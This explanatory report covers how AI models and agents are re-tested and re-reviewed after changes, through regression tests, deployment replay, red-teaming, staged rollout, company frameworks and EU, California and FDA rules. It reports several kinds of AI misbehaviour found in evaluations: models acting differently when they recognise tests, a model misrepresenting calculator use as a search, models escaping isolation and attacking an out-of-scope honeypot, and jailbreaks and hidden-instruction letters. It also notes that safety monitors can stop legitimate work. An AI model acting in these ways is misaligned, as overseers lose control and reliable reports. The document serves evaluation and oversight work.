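A manual trial of the approach covered 25 prompts on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, with three to five runs per prompt. Authentication and database code stayed fairly stable, but structured output often changed. For instance, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. Either change could break a program that reads the output, even if the model was better on average.

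One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which Chishti and colleagues say suggests a silent change by the provider. It could also be ordinary variation, because the team had few runs and no fixed version identifiers. Five runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. The trial shows that grouped tests can reveal problems an average hides, but not where an operator should set thresholds. The team set its own by intuition and lists how to set them as an open problem.

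The pass threshold and the number of test runs need to be chosen together. Suppose the gate requires 95% agreement with staff and the new version agrees on 96 of 100 requests. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to 98%, so the result is inconclusive. A rule that allows no failures would often block a version that is no worse than the old one. If both versions fail once in 1,000 runs on average, the new one has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a test of 1,000 runs.

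To set limits, Abbas and colleagues separate harms that can reasonably be priced from those that can't. The shop can price a mistaken $40 refund and weigh it against savings elsewhere. For disclosing a customer's address, it should instead set a maximum probability that applies regardless of savings. Abbas and colleagues also want such limits to hold for each affected group of customers, because the average can be acceptable even when the failure rate is high for a few. The shop should set its limits before it sees the results, since it will be tempted to relax them afterwards.

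*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) groups tests into six categories. It comes from clinical research software but fits the refund agent fairly easily. The tests and limits below are illustrative.

| Zhou's category | Test for the refund agent | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Past requests that staff have already decided | At least 95% agreement |
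| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Letters asking whether to sue the manufacturer | Agent declines or passes the letter to staff |
| Privacy and security | Letters asking about someone else's order | No disclosure in 300 runs |
| Bias and unfairness | The same complaint under different names | No difference beyond chance |
| Instability under change | Old and new versions on the same requests | Staff read every new mistake |
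| Adversarial misuse | Letters with hidden instructions | No successful attack in 300 runs |

A reviewer can run the bias test without knowing the right answer, as long as the answer should stay the same. *Alteron (2026)* applies this idea to programs that classify text. It changes the wording of an input in ways that shouldn't affect the decision and checks whether a new version changes its decision more often than the old one. In a pilot with 81 comparisons, it flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Some of the regressions were in versions with better overall scores. The shop could rephrase a complaint about a loose seam in ten ways and see whether the refund depends on the wording.

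Testing more categories also produces more false alarms. If the shop tests six independent categories at 5% significance, it has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one apparent regression even if performance hasn't changed. It should rerun a flagged category on new cases before rejecting the version.

### Replaying real work

Invented tests have a weakness that more runs can't fix: the model may recognize them and behave differently. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to reduce this problem by replaying real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the procedure:

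1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the candidate model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen before.
4. Estimate how often each known kind occurs, using a fixed grading method.
5. After release, apply the same method to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

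When asked to tell real use from tests, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For six groups of conventional tests, the figure ranged from 98.9% to 100%. The model seemed to rely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. A shop that writes its own test cases should therefore avoid customers named "Test User" and orders for "Item 1".

The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several GPT-5 models. Where a rate changed by at least half after release, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7.

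The method did less well when little had changed. For GPT-5.4, it beat a forecast of no change in only 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average. It also badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

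Agents are harder to simulate because they act on outside systems, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools, giving it the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A judge model then tried to pick the real run from pairs of one real and one simulated run. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

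OpenAI used this approach to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff. Each model redid the last turn of each conversation, with the earlier turns unchanged, and a monitor graded the results from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, about 53% fewer than Sol's 73. A gap that large would very rarely occur by chance.

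However, the simulation was less realistic than in the earlier study. The judge picked Astra's version as the real one in 42.6% of pairs. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, although those came from several models. The monitor also relied on Astra's chain of thought, which is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. These results are good evidence that Astra oversteps less than Sol in OpenAI's coding work, but weaker evidence of exactly how much less.

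Replay can't find very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The shop receives about 6,000 letters a month, so even if replaying a month of letters produced no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,000.

Replay also reveals little about a new tool, because the agent in the old conversations didn't have it. No past letter shows what the refund agent does when it can email anyone, so the shop would have to write cases for the four new pairs of a reading tool and the email tool. At 300 runs per pair, this would take 1,200 runs and still leave most longer sequences untested. Bhardwaj proposes measuring which tools and decision paths a set of tests has exercised, which would at least show the shop what it hasn't tried.

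### Attacking the new version

A fixed set of attacks can make a new model look safer than it is. OpenAI tested its models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. On high-risk biology prompts, Sol refused 5.8% and Astra 97.3%. OpenAI expected Sol to do badly because automated attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. To check that Astra had not just learned the attacks used in its training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker whose work it had kept out of the training data.

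Before release, Astra's developer reran known jailbreaks against the model and its safeguards and found no material regressions. It then searched for new methods and found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop cyberattacks. It mitigated these, but would have missed them if it had only rerun the known jailbreaks. One part of the search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialized AI chip).

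The shop can't spend that much, but it can copy the method on a small scale. A tester writes a letter with a hidden instruction, sees how the agent responds, revises the letter and tries again. The tester should run the same number of attempts against the old version, because an attack that succeeds against both exposes a weakness that the change didn't introduce.

Old attack sets also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI retired two of its prompt injection tests because recent models score close to the maximum. A test like this can still reveal a sharp fall in scores, so it is worth keeping if it takes few resources to run, but it can't show whether the new version resists harder attacks than the old one did.

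### Turning an incident into a test

Some of the most useful test cases come from past failures. In the July 2026 breach known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI's models got out of their isolation during cybersecurity tests. They were working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag.

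OpenAI based a test for later models on the incident. It chose the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of the flag in the surrounding infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack. This kind of bait is called a honeypot. A well-behaved model should leave the honeypot alone even if it keeps failing at the assigned problem.

At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of these cases. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of cases. In an updated version of the test later in September, Sol's rate was 59.6% and Astra's was still zero. OpenAI ran the models without the cybersecurity safeguards it uses in its products, so the figures don't describe ordinary use.

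Developers can spoil a test like this by training a model on it. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises that copy the honeypot or the incident, although its training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. Astra's clean result is therefore some evidence that this training carried over to a new situation. It doesn't show that Astra will always respect such limits, because the test uses only two planted services, and Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in some of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated challenges.

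The shop can also turn its own incidents into tests. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks (2026)* describes a system that does this for past faults in ordinary software. For each fault, it keeps instructions for replaying the faulty and corrected versions, validated tests, and records of the test runs. If the refund agent sends a customer's address to the wrong person, the shop should save the letter, the records the agent read, the tools' responses and the full configuration. It should then check that the old configuration fails at least some of the time and that the corrected one doesn't.

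The test should cover the general mistake as well as the exact case in the letter. The keyboard sale could become a set of cases in which the seller has chosen "always allow" for messages and a buyer makes a low offer, suggests a pickup or asks for directions. The agent would pass if it asked the seller before accepting the offer or giving out the address. If the test contained only a keyboard and a pickup at 9:15 pm, a developer could fix that one case without fixing the general mistake.

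### Releasing to a few customers and rolling back

Once a version has passed these tests and whoever is responsible has approved it, the shop can release it to a small share of customers. AWS suggests starting at 5–10% of traffic, measuring each version separately and expanding only if the results are good.

How much a staged release reveals depends on the volume of requests. If a shop gets 200 requests a day and sends 5% of them to the new version, that version handles 10 a day. It would take 30 days to reach 300 requests and about 230 days to reach the 2,300 needed to tell a 1% failure rate from 2%. At 20,000 requests a day, the same share would reach 2,300 in under three days. For a small shop, the main benefit of a staged release is limiting the damage. If the new version fails on 2% of requests, about six customers would be affected in the first month, compared with 120 in a full release.

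Staff should read a random sample of the new version's decisions to find failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, ideally without knowing which version made each decision. They can also compare the results with the forecast from the replay. If the forecast was that 3% of letters would go to staff and the real figure is 9%, the test differed from real use in some way, even if no customer has complained.

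The threshold for stopping a release should depend on how serious the harm is. One disclosure of a customer's records might be enough to stop it, while a few extra mistaken refunds might justify only a closer look. If the shop runs an ordinary 5% significance test every day and stops at the first bad result, it will get too many false alarms. Sequential tests avoid this because their thresholds account for repeated checking.

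AWS recommends that an alarm or a person be able to trigger an automated rollback, and that teams rehearse it every quarter, since a procedure that nobody has run for six months may no longer work. The shop should include the agent's memory in the rehearsal. After two weeks, the new model may have written notes that the old model has never seen, and restoring the old model would leave those notes in place. Before release, the shop tested the old model only with notes that the old model had written, so the restored agent would again be an untested combination. The shop can either restore an earlier copy of the notes, and lose two weeks of customer information, or test beforehand whether the old model can work with the new model's notes.

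## When do AI companies review their own models and agents again?

The shop can test its own agent, but it can't easily check whether the underlying model would help someone build a biological weapon or hack into a power company, so it depends on the model's developer for that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for assessing such dangers, and each has to decide when to reassess a model it has already approved.

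### What brings a change under OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks AI abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that improves AI itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical model creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is developing a Critical one.

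The review can produce two documents. The Capabilities Report gives the results of automated tests, which every covered model undergoes before release. The Safeguards Report explains how severe harm could occur in the planned deployment, which safeguards would prevent it and how well they work.

OpenAI applies this process to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. It gives four examples:

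- a frontier model that it plans to release externally
- an agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including a significant agent used only inside the company
- a significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions that makes an earlier report "no longer reasonably applicable"
- an incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability

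Changes in deployment conditions matter most for agents, because they can happen while the model stays the same. OpenAI's examples include letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features. If a Safeguards Report relied on a model having no internet access, giving the model a browser would undermine the report, but giving it a calculator probably wouldn't. This test is sensible because it depends on whether the old evidence still applies. But OpenAI gives no numerical threshold for "significant", so the result depends heavily on who applies the test.

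The Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders, settles unclear cases, reviews the reports and recommends whether to deploy. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision, and can do so without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Events outside the company can also prompt a reassessment. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better harnesses and prompting methods, and it commits to reassessing its evaluations as those methods change. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if it judges that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully, announces the change and stays more protective than the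 competitor.

### Fine-tuned models and Steven Adler's objection

Developers often adapt a finished model instead of training a new one. They may fine-tune it (train it further on narrower data), distil it (train a smaller model to imitate it), or quantize it (store its weights with fewer digits so that it takes less computing power to run). In a footnote to its framework, OpenAI ordinarily asks for no additional safety measures for an adapted model if the original was below the High threshold, unless there is reason to believe capability has increased significantly.

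The exemption makes most sense for quantized and distilled models, which are usually no more capable than the original. It is harder to justify for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning can add ability in the area it targets. A practical difficulty is that a team needs some reason to suspect a jump in capability before it runs the tests that would reveal one.

The exemption probably covers fewer of OpenAI's leading models than it once did. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), in February the company first deployed a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The footnote doesn't exempt a version distilled from such a model, although the original model's Safeguards Report may still cover it.

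Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, raised a related objection on X when the revised framework came out in April 2025. He wrote that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and had left this out of its list of changes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had called for testing versions fine-tuned for a specific kind of misuse, to learn the worst that an attacker could get out of a model. In the revision, fine-tuning is one of several methods that OpenAI may use depending on how much access it expects people to have, and the example given is a model whose weights it will release.

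Adler was right that OpenAI's list of 12 key changes does not mention dropping this requirement. One change it lists is more detail on how the company draws out a model's abilities.

The revised framework partly addresses the substance of this issue. OpenAI says it tests with the highest-capability settings, the best available harnesses and a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests. For a product that people can use only by sending prompts, these tests may come close to what an attacker could achieve. If OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune the model, that change in deployment conditions could trigger another review.

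That answer is weaker if someone steals the weights, because a thief could fine-tune a model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI relies on security controls to prevent theft, but it can't know how much those controls matter without estimating what a fine-tuned copy could do.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the framework's new structure more sensible and welcomes its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance is enough. On that view, even if a well-drafted trigger starts a review, almost any evidence could be enough to pass it.

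### When OpenAI updates a report

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework uses a lower threshold for harm. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

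OpenAI records its assessment of each covered model in a Model Report. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, it commits to updating the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. Possible causes include further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a serious incident, and a material increase in risk from the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems". The last of these matters for agents because OpenAI could have to update a report after connecting an unchanged model to something new.

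For its most capable models, OpenAI also checks every six months whether the report needs an update. It considers an update unnecessary in any of these cases:

- The model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

On its own, the exemption for unchanged capabilities would let OpenAI ignore a riskier integration at the six-month check. The broader duty to update a report when its basis no longer holds should still apply, but someone has to notice the added risk. The exemption for a forthcoming model saves OpenAI from revising a report just before it publishes a new one. It helps the shop less, because an operator that has pinned the old model may keep using it for a year after the more capable one appears.

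OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk has materially changed. The results can show whether OpenAI needs to add safeguards or update its report. The tests could reveal an unexpected jump in a fine-tuned model that the older framework's footnote might miss. But OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run them, so an operator can't assume that every update has been tested this way.

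The table shows how the two frameworks would probably treat four changes.

| Change | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases a new frontier model | Full set of automated tests and a Capabilities Report | New Model Report |
| OpenAI fine-tunes a model that is below High | Ordinarily no additional safety measures | Possibly lighter tests |
| OpenAI puts a released model into an always-on agent | New review if the old reports no longer fit | Updated report if the integration materially raises the risk |
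| A customer gives a released model a refund tool | None | None |

### How OpenAI reviewed dots and Astra

OpenAI's dots gave GPT-6 Astra, an already released model, a much wider scope. Astra already had a system card, and OpenAI published an appendix for dots rather than a new card. It also prepared a Safeguards Report and obtained a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group.

This fits the rule on deployment conditions. The weights were the same, so the earlier evidence about what Astra can do still applied. But an always-on agent could cause harm in ways that the earlier safeguards might not cover, so OpenAI concentrated on the new product's behaviour and protections.

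The dots process is good evidence that a developer can review a change of scope without starting over, but weaker evidence about smaller changes. Dots were a new product with a name and a launch date, so someone was bound to ask about approval. If OpenAI later gave them a longer time budget, and then another connection to an outside service, each change might look too minor to make the existing Safeguards Report inapplicable. Together, the changes could still make dots quite different from the product that the group reviewed.

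The review of Astra began with test results while the model was still in development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said that evaluations over the previous few days had left it unable to rule out Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI already monitored all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, including ordinary work by staff. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

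On 1 September, OpenAI formally rated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It had already paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and held back some larger runs for longer while it tightened isolation and monitoring. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls.

It is debatable whether this complied with the framework's rule that OpenAI must halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate standards for safeguards. OpenAI had adopted stricter controls before it made the formal rating, but it had been unable to rule out Critical since early August, and according to its governance framework, it has treated models as crossing a threshold in such circumstances. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework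 before any model became Critical. It announced plans in August to revise the framework, but appears not to have published a new version by the time Astra reached that level.

OpenAI has since described a more regular process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The process divides a model's life into research, internal use by staff and external release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the company relies most on sandboxes and monitoring, because it has less evidence that the model is aligned. As the model gains wider access, its own behaviour and the controls on the whole system matter more. The company says these decisions "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group, so that group doesn't necessarily take part in every safety review.

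OpenAI now seems to review more than major launches. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, whose version number suggests an incremental update, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to put this proposal into practice.

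### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic relies more on scheduled reviews. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires it to publish Risk Reports, which assess its models together and explain whether their benefits justify the risks. When Anthropic introduced these reports in February 2026, it planned to publish one every three to six months. If it released a significantly more capable model between reports, it would publish a discussion of how that model changed the analysis. A revision in May refined the rules for these updates on individual models (Anthropic, 2026).

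A fixed schedule can catch small changes that add up but would not individually trigger a review, and it sets deadlines that outsiders can check. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed tests. The concern is reasonable, but a change made just after one round could then wait twice as long for the next.

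Anthropic has also triggered reviews by comparing a new model with an old one. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had judged that the model did not cross the relevant threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic acknowledged that this threshold was becoming harder to rule out, and that its judgement was more subjective than it would like. Because the comparison with Opus 4.5 triggered the report, Anthropic didn't need to settle that judgement first.

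One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A company could therefore move an unchanged model towards this threshold by giving it more access. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply mainly inside major AI companies in the near term, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors, and perhaps later in government. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) accordingly has sections on unreleased models and on review before internal deployment.

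According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before crossing the next threshold. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but it means that a new Risk Report can identify a danger without obliging Anthropic to stop. Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it considers that appropriate.

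Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework focuses on changes in the model. In the original version of May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The fine-tuning test would catch gradual improvement that no single update made obvious. In the September 2025 version, the company committed to assessing a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions of the model if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Giving an unchanged model an extra tool would probably not require a new assessment under these criteria, even if the tool made the resulting agent more dangerous.

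### Why a refund tool falls outside these policies

The harms in these frameworks are far larger than any the shop's agent could cause. With a limit of $50 per refund, the agent would have to issue 20 million mistaken refunds to lose $1 billion, the lower of OpenAI's two financial thresholds. Anthropic's policy concerns catastrophic risks such as existential threats and the destabilization of global systems. An agent with an email tool could send one customer's address to another, which is a serious privacy breach, but none of the three companies would reassess its model under these frameworks because the shop had added that tool.

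The companies acknowledge this. OpenAI notes that its other safety work covers many less severe harms, and Anthropic addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI's tests of dots also counted moderate scope violations, which are far from catastrophic. But those tests covered OpenAI's own product, with its own confirmation policy and monitoring. The shop can use them to learn what kinds of mistakes to look for, but it still has to test its own tools and instructions.

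A weakness shared by many small agents could cause a large total loss. Suppose attackers found one message that tricked a particular model into paying false claims, and used it against 1,000 businesses. If each business paid 20,000 refunds of $50 in a day, the total would be $1 billion. That is an extreme case, and most businesses would notice sooner. The model's provider might be able to see the pattern across its customers, which no single business could do by reviewing its own refund tool.

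A provider's review can also change the shop's agent. OpenAI released Astra with safety monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that looks unauthorized. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In software that calls the model directly, as the shop's agent probably does, the task stops. OpenAI warns that the monitors can also stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If a monitor stopped the refund agent after it had paid a customer but before it had recorded the payment, another copy of the agent might pay the customer again. The shop would need to test for that before moving to Astra.

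## When do laws and regulators require a new review?

The AI companies' frameworks don't cover the shop's refund agent, but a law might. Regulators who require a review before release also need a rule for deciding when a changed system counts as a new one. That rule may require another review after a change in the model, in what the system can do or access, or in what people use it for.

### Substantial modification in the EU's AI Act

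The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. Before a high-risk system is sold or put into use, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements for things such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and releases it or puts it into use under their own name. The shop is therefore probably the provider of its refund agent, even though another company supplies the model.

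*Article 43* of the Act, in the European Commission's published text, requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same organization goes on using the system. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that does at least one of two things:

- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements.
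- It alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The definition doesn't mention models, tools or permissions, so a change to any of them can count if its effect is large enough. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, discusses the case of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification, because the purpose has shifted and the new data and functions may change the risks.

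Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu, which could change who gets an interview without any new code or data. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer version that significantly affects accuracy. According to CERRE, whether that replacement counts depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated such updates.

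Under *Article 25*, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, becomes that system's provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then cooperate with the new one, for example by disclosing known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

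A new conformity assessment is usually less onerous than it sounds, because for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, other than biometrics, the provider carries it out without an outside body. CERRE also points to the Commission's *Blue Guide* on product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. The guide is not binding law, but under its approach a provider could change the language model without retesting a payment limit.

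### What applies in December 2026

None of this binds anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not change the definition of substantial modification or the duty to reassess, but they have no high-risk systems to apply to until those dates.

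The Omnibus also clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market when the rules begin. Their providers do not have to comply until they make a "significant change" to the design. This gives companies a reason to release a system early and then leave it unchanged, or to describe later changes as minor. The recital on the grace period gives no examples of a significant change, so it is unclear whether moving to a new model version would end the grace period.

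The exception for planned changes is also unsettled. Besides the wording of the definition, Article 43(4) contains an explicit exception for systems that continue to learn after release, as long as the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Recital 128 describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which does not fit the refund agent well because its model stays fixed until someone replaces it. The provider of a similar high-risk agent would probably have to rely on the general definition and show that it had planned for new model versions, but it is unclear how detailed the plan must be. In June 2026, CERRE reported that the Commission's AI Office was still developing its guidelines.

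CERRE suggests that the guidelines should list the kinds of change that could affect compliance. Its own list includes fine-tuning the model, adding external tools, revising system prompts, reconfiguring filters and changing human oversight. All three of the shop's proposals would fit on that list. CERRE also warns that too broad a reading would discourage companies from improving their systems, and proposes a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. They would benefit from a narrow reading, but the periodic check would give them more work.

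### The EU's rules for the underlying model

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models. Its rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

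The strictest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement from the experts who led the drafting of the safety rules, who assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. These companies can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to meet this code.

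Under the Code, a developer sends the AI Office a Model Report before releasing a model. Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report on much the same grounds as OpenAI's framework, such as further training, a serious incident or a material change in the model's use. Its examples also include access to additional tools. If the developer deliberately makes a change that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change, but it can reuse parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

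Under the Code, a new tool may therefore be a reason for reassessment even if the model's weights stay the same, but the model's developer, not the shop, is responsible for reassessing.

The Code also requires an update at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with the exemptions described earlier for OpenAI. One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been assessed. To qualify, the model must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

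- The developer can foresee no materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- There are no known differences in the model's design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would be expected to increase the risk.

A smaller version of an assessed model could pass this test fairly easily, but a more capable successor usually couldn't, even if it behaved better. For example, GPT-6 Astra would presumably fail the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol on cyberattacks, although it overstepped less often.

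A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model may also become the provider of a new one. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses the Commission's rule of thumb that this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^24, far more than a shop would use for fine-tuning. Switching from one version to another doesn't count as modifying a model.

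Computing power is easy to count but is an imperfect guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. A report from the EU's Joint Research Centre discusses measuring the change more directly, by comparing the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to individual questions. Comparing answers would also show where the modified model does worse. The report offers these comparisons as one part of a broader assessment of whether a modified model is legally new.

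### California's law on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. When such a company releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, it must publish a transparency report, including the model's intended uses and restrictions. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

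SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each of the larger companies to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model qualifies. This lets a company fit the test to its own models, but two companies could treat similar updates differently and both comply. The public can at least check whether a company follows its published test. The law requires the company to disclose information, but not to get a regulator's approval before the release.

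The larger companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Because the summaries are due on a schedule, the duty doesn't depend on anyone deciding that a model has changed enough to require one.

### Medical software and plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving changes before they happen. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*, manufacturers generally have to submit a new application when a software change could significantly alter a device's safety and effectiveness, or when there is a major change in its intended use. Manufacturers of AI software may want to retrain it often, so they could have to repeat this process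 for fairly similar changes.

A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer describe such changes in its original application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes later without a new application for each, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes. The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024, and the current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarizes:

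1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. A protocol for developing, validating and implementing them.
3. An assessment of their impact, including benefits and risks.

In an early example, the FDA authorized Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan for future modifications in February 2020. A plan for software like this might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from more kinds of patients. The plan's protocol would specify the test images and the minimum image quality before retraining began, and its impact assessment would cover whether better results for one group could come with worse results for another.

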